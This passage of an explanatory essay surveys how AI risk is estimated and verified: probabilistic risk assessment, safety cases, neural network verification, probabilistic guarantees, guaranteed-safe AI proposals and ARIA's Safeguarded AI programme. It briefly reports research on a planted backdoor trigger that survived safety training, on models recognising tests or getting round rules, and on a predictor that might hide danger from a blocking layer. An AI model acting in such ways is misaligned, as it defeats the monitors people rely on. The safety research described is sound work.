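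The ratings are judgements rather than measurements, and some are doubtful. The paper's table lists iterated amplification as not prone to deception or collusion, but the text says that it may be prone to both. A shared condition shows that two techniques could fail together, but not how often they would. Dung and Mai do cite some experimental support. Hubinger and colleagues planted a hidden trigger that made a model misbehave. Human feedback, training on examples of good behaviour and training on deliberately difficult inputs did not remove it, even in combination.

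The analysis leaves out monitoring and other controls on a deployed model. These layers are the most likely to fail for different reasons, particularly if they do not depend on a language model.

### Is a rough estimate better than none?

In *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI* (2025), Wisakanto and colleagues propose adapting the nuclear industry's methods to AI. Assessors would trace the paths from a model's abilities to possible harm, then place the likelihood and severity of each in broad bands. They would record their evidence and assumptions, and a report card would combine the results.

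For example, suppose an analyst wants to know how many seriously damaging cyberattacks a model will make possible each year. The analyst estimates that 1,000 people will try to misuse it, one in ten will get past the safeguards, one in 20 of those will carry out a successful attack, and one in five of those attacks will do serious damage:

1,000 × 0.1 × 0.05 × 0.2 = 1 attack a year

None of these four numbers comes from long records like those kept for valves. If each could be wrong by a factor of three either way, and the errors are independent, the result could typically be wrong by a factor of about nine. If one mistaken assumption about attackers' skill shifts all four in the same direction, the factor is 81, and the true figure could be anything from 81 attacks a year to one in 81 years. Touzet and colleagues complain that published estimates tend to overlook this kind of dependence.

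Touzet and colleagues still argue for making such estimates. They regard the scores developers mostly publish, which measure what a model can do, only as inputs to a risk estimate. A hacking score does not show who will use the model, against which targets, or with what result. The researchers write that nobody can weigh one risk against another, or against the benefits, without a likelihood and a severity for each scenario.

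The cyberattack example partly supports them. If the public will accept only one such attack in 1,000 years, even the most optimistic estimate is more than ten times too high, which is enough to show that the model needs stronger safeguards. A safeguard that halves the number of people who get through also halves the estimate, whatever the other three numbers are. But if the limit is one attack in ten years, the estimate is too rough to show whether the model meets it. A developer who wants to release the model could choose figures near the favourable end of each range, and an outsider would struggle to show that those figures were wrong. Rough estimates, like fault trees, are therefore safer for ranking dangers and ruling out bad designs than for approving a release.

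### How much confidence does a safety case deserve?

Developers and government institutes have also begun to write assurance cases, usually called safety cases, for the most advanced models. One common argument is that a model lacks the ability to do serious harm. Another is that monitors and other controls would prevent the harm even if the model were capable of it.

Touzet and colleagues argue that these cases cannot replace risk modelling, because a case is built to support a particular claim, not to find every way that harm could occur. They would use the risk model as evidence within the case.

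Assessors cannot calculate a confidence figure for the finished argument from their confidence in each claim alone, because the figure also depends on how their doubts are related, which nobody has measured. Suppose a case depends on 20 claims and the assessors are 95% confident in each. If the doubts are independent, the chance that all 20 claims are true is 0.95²⁰, or 36%. If all the doubts have the same source, the chance is 95%. If no two claims would ever be false together, the doubts add up to 100% and the chance is zero. The figure could therefore be anywhere from 0% to 95%.

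In *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (2025), Barrett and colleagues tried to quantify confidence in a safety case about cyber misuse. They found it difficult to reach a number, but the attempt exposed ways to improve the argument. Bloomfield and Rushby's method, Assurance 2.0, puts more weight on searching for reasons the argument might be wrong and addressing each one. This suits general-purpose models better because a single doubt, such as whether the model recognised that it was being tested, can undermine many claims.

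Bloomfield and Rushby also criticised the AI safety frameworks they had read by late 2024 for relying on weak evidence, such as experts' attempts to provoke bad behaviour, and on adjusting the model when something went wrong. They compared relying on such adjustments to "the fox guarding the henhouse". None of the frameworks mentioned building a system around a guard. Separate classifiers and monitors now address part of that criticism, at least where they do not share the model's weaknesses.

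### What developers have agreed to do

The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, is voluntary, but developers can use it to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. For the most advanced models, signatories agree to model how serious risks could lead to harm, estimate the probability and severity of that harm, and compare the result with criteria set in advance. The estimate may be a number, a score or a description. Developers choose the criteria themselves and define them mainly by what a model can do, so the code allows the practice that Touzet and colleagues criticise.

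Anthropic rates the overall risk from misaligned behaviour in words. In 2026 it raised its rating from "very low" to "low", a change that its system card for Mythos 5.1 attributes to greater uncertainty after the incidents in hacking tests. A verbal rating avoids implying more precision than the evidence supports, but it cannot be compared with a limit such as one accident in 10,000 years, and readers may disagree about what it means.

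The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz agrees with the rating of "low" for Mythos 5.2 and thinks Anthropic's process usually leads to good decisions, but he objects to how the company reaches them. In *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, Mowshowitz (2026) writes that Anthropic gathers a lot of data and then decides by "vibes" whether a model has crossed a threshold. In one exercise on biological threats, graders estimated that reproducing the teams' work without the model would have taken 15 working days, up from 8.4 for Opus 5.5. Anthropic concluded that Mythos 5.2 had not reached its next threshold for biological risk. Mowshowitz agreed, but asked what result would have counted as reaching it.

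## Can learned systems be given provable guarantees?

Tests leave so much uncertain about general-purpose models that some researchers want mathematical guarantees instead. A trained neural network is a long formula with fixed numbers, so engineers can prove things about it even though nobody chose those numbers by hand. So far they have mostly proved narrow properties of fairly small networks.

### Following a range through a network

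Suppose a tiny network sets a robot's speed from two sensor readings: x₁, which ranges from 0 to 2, and x₂, which ranges from 0 to 1. One neuron calculates x₁ + x₂ and another calculates x₁ − x₂, and each replaces a negative result with zero. The speed is the first neuron's output minus the second's. The engineers want to prove that it never exceeds 2.5 metres per second.

They can't try every pair of readings, because there are infinitely many, but they can calculate the range of each neuron's output. The sum lies between 0 and 3. The difference lies between −1 and 2, and replacing negative values with zero makes that range 0 to 2. This gives an upper bound on the speed of 3 − 0 = 3, which is over the limit.

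This bound is correct but too loose. The sum reaches 3 only when x₁ is 2 and x₂ is 1. The difference is then 1, so the actual speed is 2. The engineers can tighten the bound by dividing up the range of x₁ and repeating the calculation for each part:

| Range of x₁ | Sum neuron | Difference neuron | Speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 2 (undivided) | 0 to 3 | 0 to 2 | −2 to 3 |
| 0 to 1 | 0 to 2 | 0 to 1 | −1 to 2 |
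| 1 to 1.5 | 1 to 2.5 | 0 to 1.5 | −0.5 to 2.5 |
| 1.5 to 2 | 1.5 to 3 | 0.5 to 2 | −0.5 to 2.5 |

None of the three parts allows more than 2.5, so the limit holds for every pair of readings. In larger networks, the main difficulty is the number of parts to check, which in the worst case doubles with each extra neuron.

The best-known early proofs concern ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for drones. Its designers stored the best advice for each situation in tables of about 2 gigabytes, and researchers trained 45 small networks to approximate these tables. In 2017 Guy Katz and colleagues at Stanford proved several properties of these networks. For example, when another aircraft is straight ahead and approaching, within stated ranges of distance and speed, the network never advises that no turn is needed. They also found an input for which one network violated a different property.

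Researchers now compare their tools in a yearly competition, described in Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*. The winning tool, α,β-CROWN, also propagates bounds and divides the problem, but it keeps track of how each neuron depends on the inputs, which makes the bounds tighter. The tasks included these networks:

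| Network | Adjustable numbers | Inputs | Property to prove |
|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu | 13,000 | 5 | Safe advice in stated situations |
| Aircraft part wear | 60,000 to 262,000 | 400 to 800 | Predicted remaining life stays in the expected range |
| Small vision transformers | 68,000 to 76,000 | 3,072 | A picture keeps its label after tiny changes |
| VGGNet16, an image classifier | 138 million | 150,528 | A picture keeps its label when chosen pixels change |

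Researchers and companies proposed these tasks as challenges, so the sizes do not show what the tools managed to prove. A tool scores nothing on a task if it runs out of time. Large language models often have hundreds of billions of adjustable numbers.

Even a finished proof may not exactly describe the running network. Many tools assume exact arithmetic, but computers round numbers, so a speed proved to be at most 2.5 could come out slightly higher on a real processor. Ladner and colleagues tightened the competition's rules on such borderline cases, but they acknowledge that a result very close to a limit can still depend on the software that runs the network.

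### Why nobody can prove that no pedestrian is missed

The inputs to ACAS Xu are distances, angles and speeds, which also appear in the rules that engineers want to check, whereas a camera supplies only brightness values. To prove that a network never misses a pedestrian, engineers would need a formula that specifies exactly which images show a pedestrian. That formula would itself be a perfect pedestrian detector, so they would no longer need the network.

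Engineers usually prove local robustness instead, which means that the network gives a particular picture the same label when its pixels change slightly. In the competition's vision transformer task, each brightness value may change by at most 1/255 of its range, which a person would hardly notice. But the two networks in that task label only about 60% of ordinary pictures correctly. If a network mislabels a picture, a proof of robustness would guarantee that it gives the same wrong label to every version of the picture within that limit.

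Another approach is to put a model of the camera in front of the network. In one competition task, a network steers an aircraft along a taxiway using camera images. The researchers joined it to a second network that generates the image from the aircraft's position and heading, plus two numbers that represent changes in the surroundings. They could then define the property to be proved in terms of position and heading instead of pixels. A proof covers only images the generator can produce, so it would not apply to a snowy taxiway if the generator never produces snow.

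### Guarantees that include a probability

Randomised smoothing gives a robustness guarantee for a network of any size, because engineers only have to run the network, not analyse it. They add random noise to many copies of a picture and take the most common answer. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter proved in 2019 that if the network gives this answer on a share p of all noisy copies, and p is more than half, the most common answer cannot change within a distance

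R = σ × Φ⁻¹(p)

of the original picture. Here σ is the strength of the noise, and Φ⁻¹(p) is the point on a standard bell curve with a share p of the curve below it.

Suppose each brightness value runs from 0 to 1, σ is 0.5, and the network finds a pedestrian in 900 of 1,000 noisy copies. The engineers can be 99.9% confident that p is at least about 0.87, which gives a radius of 0.56. The distance is the square root of the sum of the squared changes. The guarantee therefore covers changing one value by half its range, but not changing all 150,528 values of a VGGNet16 picture by 1/255, which gives a distance of 1.5. A larger σ can extend the radius, but it makes the pictures harder to recognise.

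Conformal prediction can guarantee how often a model's list of possible answers includes the right one. Suppose a hospital has 999 scans with known diagnoses. For each scan, it records a score for how unlikely the model considered the true diagnosis, then sorts the scores from lowest to highest. For a new scan, the model lists every diagnosis whose score is no higher than the 950th. If the new patient comes from the same mix as the earlier ones, the true diagnosis's score is equally likely to take any of the 1,000 places in the ranking. The true diagnosis therefore has at least a 95% chance of being on the model's list.

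The 95% guarantee is mathematical and holds however bad the model is, although a bad model will produce long lists. But it is an average over patients. If 5% of them have a rare tumour, the lists could include the right diagnosis for only 38% of those patients and 98% of the others, and the average would still be 95%. Guaranteeing a very low error rate also takes as much data as ordinary testing does. A useful list with a one-in-a-million error rate would require about a million scans with known diagnoses.

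*Towards provable probabilistic safety for scalable embodied AI systems* (He, Fan and colleagues, 2025) argues that a probabilistic guarantee should be the goal for AI that controls cars, robots and other physical equipment. A deterministic proof has to show that the system is safe in every possible scenario. A probabilistic proof would have to show only that the total probability of the unsafe scenarios is below an agreed threshold. Developers would then improve the system and lower the threshold in stages. The paper's example thresholds range from 10⁻⁴ per item for robots that handle objects to 10⁻⁹ per flight hour for aircraft.

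This is more achievable than proving that a driverless car can never crash, which reportedly nobody has done. The difficulty is weighting the simulated conditions correctly. If a simulator makes black ice a hundred times rarer than it is on real roads, the calculated risk from black ice will be a hundred times too low, however rigorous the rest of the proof. This is the old problem of the operational profile, and a proof needs a justified limit on how far the simulated profile can differ from the real one.

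### The case for guarantees on advanced AI

Some researchers want much stronger guarantees for future systems that might be more capable than people. In *Provably safe systems*, Tegmark and Omohundro (2023) argue that an AI system, however intelligent, cannot prove something false or do something that is provably impossible. Because proofs are easy to check, people could accept one even from an AI they do not trust.

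In "Provably Safe Systems", Tegmark and Omohundro do not expect to prove much about today's language models, whose inner workings look too messy. They propose that neural networks discover useful methods, which AI tools then rewrite as conventional programs that carry proofs of their own safety. Computers, drones and DNA synthesisers would run only programs with a suitable proof. The plan would avoid having to verify huge networks, but only if somebody can turn what those networks have learned into ordinary code, which nobody has done for anything like a full language model.

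Filters also have a mathematical limit. *No Perfect Guardrail & No Perfect Guard* (2026) considers a filter that must block every output a policy forbids and pass every output it permits. If the language model can produce any text, such a filter exists only if an algorithm can always decide whether an output breaks the policy. For some precise policies, no such algorithm exists. For example, no algorithm can decide for every program whether it will eventually delete a certain file. Tegmark and Omohundro's plan could still work despite this limit, because their computers would reject any program that lacks a proof of safety. They would block every forbidden program, along with some harmless ones that nobody had proved safe.

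Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, set out a broader programme, which accepts a proven limit on the probability of harm as well as a proof that harm cannot happen. Each guarantee has three parts. A world model describes how the system's actions affect its surroundings, a safety specification says which effects are acceptable, and a verifier checks that the system meets the specification according to the model. They rank the options for each part by how much safety it would provide:

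| Part | Near the bottom of the scale | In the middle | At the top |
|---|---|---|---|
| World model | A trained simulator that nobody can inspect | Models of cause and effect that experts have audited | None, because the specification holds in every possible world |
| Specification | Human judges use their intuition | Hand-written rules for limited properties | Everything that people might want in any context |
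| Verifier | Improvised tests | An automated search for failures that uses the system's internal states | A proof or bound that people can read and check |

Dalrymple and colleagues point out that engineers can sometimes specify the safety of a whole car precisely even though they cannot define correct object detection. For example, "the car never hits a person" is a clear rule about positions. Checking it still requires a world model that covers what the camera will see. Because people's behaviour is hard to predict, Dalrymple and colleagues suggest modelling a set of possible actions and requiring the system to be safe for all of them. The warehouse robot's guard did this in a simple way, by allowing for somebody walking straight towards the robot at 1.6 metres a second.

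### Must the gravest risks have zero probability?

Touzet and colleagues reach a similar position by comparing nuclear power, aviation, cybersecurity, finance and submarines. They find that all five combine probability estimates with deterministic requirements, and recommend the same combination for advanced AI. For some harms, they go further and argue that "the probability of their occurrence must be zero" and that developers should have to supply deterministic proofs of safety. They consider this in line with common practice in other industries.

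The first recommendation follows from their comparison, but the second does not. The fixed rules in these industries rarely show that an accident is impossible:

| Sector | Fixed rule or method | What it leaves possible |
|---|---|---|
| Nuclear power | The plant withstands a list of severe accidents | Accidents that are not on the list |
| Aviation | The aircraft can climb after losing one engine | The loss of every engine |
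| Finance | The bank survives a severe market scenario | A worse market |
| Submarines | Inspectors have evidence for the hull and its parts | Failures that the evidence missed |
| Cybersecurity | Analysts score known weaknesses by severity | Attacks through unknown weaknesses |

Nuclear regulators still set a target above zero for the frequency of core damage, and the submarine programme promises only "maximum reasonable assurance". An AI rule modelled on these industries would require a system to stay safe after particular failures, however unlikely. For example, a laboratory might have to show that a model cannot start a DNA synthesiser even if the model's training and one of its monitors both fail.

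The worst outcomes from AI might be far more serious than a reactor accident, and so may deserve a stricter standard. But the argument for that standard then depends on how bad those outcomes would be, and practice in other industries no longer supports it.

Touzet and colleagues also explain why even an ordinary deterministic analysis is difficult for general-purpose AI. Nobody can list all the credible accidents for a system with so many uses, models can find ways around rules, and developers cannot safely stage a real loss of control as a test. They therefore call for research into verifiable AI designs.

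### A bound that needs the right theory

In *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?*, Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2024) propose a guarantee that does not require a single agreed world model. They compare it to consulting a committee whose members have different theories of the world, one of which is correct. Averaging the members' predictions is risky because the one with the correct theory may be in the minority. Always believing the most pessimistic member is safe but would rule out almost every action. They therefore consider both how much harm a theory predicts and how well it fits the evidence.

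Suppose an AI system proposes a new drug dose, and there are three theories of how the drug works:

| Theory | Probability given the evidence | Chance of harm it predicts | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 90% | 0.1% | 0.0009 |
| B | 9% | 20% | 0.018 |
| C | 1% | 90% | 0.009 |

The products sum to 2.8%, which is the average predicted chance of harm. The method instead picks the theory with the largest product, B, and uses its prediction of 20% as the bound. If the hospital accepts a risk of at most 5%, it rejects the dose, even though the average is below that limit.

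The bound holds if the true theory is also the most probable one. B's product is at least as large as the true theory's, and B is no more probable, so B must predict at least as much harm. The bound of 20% is far above the real risk of 0.1% if A is true, but it is wrong if C is true, because the real risk is then 90%.

Bengio and colleagues show that, with enough independent observations, the true theory becomes and remains the most probable. Their proof does not establish how many observations are enough, so a user may not know whether they have reached that number. They also derive bounds for data that are not independent, but these hold only with a certain probability.

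All the bounds require the true theory to have had some probability at the start. If all three theories leave out a second drug that the patient is taking, more data will raise the probability of whichever fits best. That theory could predict every past case correctly and still miss the danger to the next patient. No one can list every possible theory of the world, so the requirement is much harder to meet for an AI system that acts in society than for a machine with a few known ways to fail.

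*Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) applies this approach to Scientist AI, the proposed system that explains and predicts but does not pursue goals. A separate layer would use its predictions to block actions that look too dangerous. Training might accidentally produce a predictor that hides danger. To do serious damage, such a predictor would have to underestimate harm in a coordinated way across many questions, but the training never rewards a predictor for the consequences of its answers. The paper proves, under assumptions about the training, that such a predictor is unlikely to emerge.

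The guarantee measures harm against what a perfect reasoner would conclude from the available data, not against what will happen. It does not cover honest mistakes caused by a lack of data or computing power, or deliberate misuse. If nobody has recorded the dangerous drug combination, a predictor could approve the dose and still meet the guarantee. The design is also incomplete. For example, the paper sets requirements for the step that separates facts from people's claims about them, but does not provide a finished method.

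### Can anyone model the world well enough?

Andrew Dickson argued in a 2024 essay on the limits of formal verification for AI safety that proofs apply to symbols and not to the physical world. A proof that a DNA sequence is harmless would need accurate measurements of the bodies in question and an accurate model of the human body, which biologists do not have. A proof about a machine holds only while the machine matches its description, so somebody has to keep checking the machine for wear and tampering.

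Dalrymple and colleagues partly concede the charge that the world is too complex to model. They note that even a perfect model of physics would not reveal whether a molecule is toxic without facts about human cells. But they offer three replies to the charge.

One reply is that a guarantee can allow for errors in the model. If the model is wrong with probability at most ε at each step, a system proved safe under the model will stay safe for n steps with probability at least (1 − ε)ⁿ. This is sound, but the guarantee weakens quickly as the steps add up. A controller that acts ten times a second takes 864,000 steps a day, so even if ε is one in a million, the guaranteed probability of a safe day is only 42%.

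They also argue that an AI system able to carry out complicated, dangerous plans reliably must model the world well, so good enough models must be possible. This argument seems weaker, because the system needs only one plan that works, whereas a safety model has to cover every plan that might work. The system's model could also be a neural network that nobody can inspect.

Finally, they reply that every approach to safety rests on assumptions about the world, and that a world model at least makes those assumptions explicit. This is true and a good reason to build such models, but explicit assumptions can still be false.

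Dickson's objection is weaker against narrower guarantees. It seems infeasible to prove that a DNA synthesiser makes only harmless sequences, but proving that its software rejects every sequence on a list of known pathogens is an ordinary software verification problem. This narrower guarantee would not protect against a new pathogen. Dalrymple and colleagues recommend starting with tasks of this sort.

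Bloomfield and Rushby object that the guaranteed-safe programme covers only three of their eight steps in engineering a critical system. Its world model, specification and verifier roughly correspond to describing the environment, setting safety requirements and verifying the system. The programme helps less with finding the hazards and checking that the requirements deal with all of them, which is where the 737 MAX's developers went wrong. Dalrymple and colleagues expect AI to help by criticising draft specifications and finding cases where two drafts differ. That could expose many mistakes, but people would still have to decide which draft is right.

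### ARIA's change of plan

Dalrymple designed Safeguarded AI, a £59 million programme at ARIA, a British government research funder. It is the largest test of these ideas described here. The original plan, published in early 2024, was to use advanced AI in areas such as power grids with mathematical guarantees. Success was supposed to persuade governments and companies to release powerful AI only behind a "gatekeeper" that checks its actions.

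The programme has since changed course. In ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), Dalrymple explains why he cancelled a competition to fund a team that would train specialised AI for the programme. General models had improved faster than he expected, and he thought they would soon have many of the necessary skills. Nora Ammann has replaced him as director. Her revised plan, *Safeguarded AI* (May 2026), moves the £18 million set aside for that work into tools for writing and checking proofs. She also judges that timely international agreement on gatekeepers has become less likely. The programme now aims to make society more resilient to AI, starting with cybersecurity.

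According to its web page, ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* programme has allocated £22 million to eight projects that test whether AI can help prove the security of widely used software and hardware, including code on millions of Android devices. ARIA dropped a planned second round of funding for physical systems, but existing projects, such as those on pharmaceutical supply chains, continue. The new focus is better suited to proof, because a program's security properties are much easier to specify than an AI system's effects on the world.

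Some of the theoretical work still concerns learned systems, and ARIA's *Funded projects* lists teams working on proof certificates for AI agents and neural controllers. A certificate is a mathematical object that is hard to find but easy to check. For a controller that should keep a power grid stable, it might be a function of the grid's state that behaves like the height of a ball in a bowl. If the controller's actions always lower its value, the grid must settle down. A neural network can search for such a function, and a small, trusted program can check it. The guarantee still depends on the model of the grid. The programme is due to finish at the end of 2027, and in May 2026 Ammann had not decided whether to open another funding round for applications in 2027.
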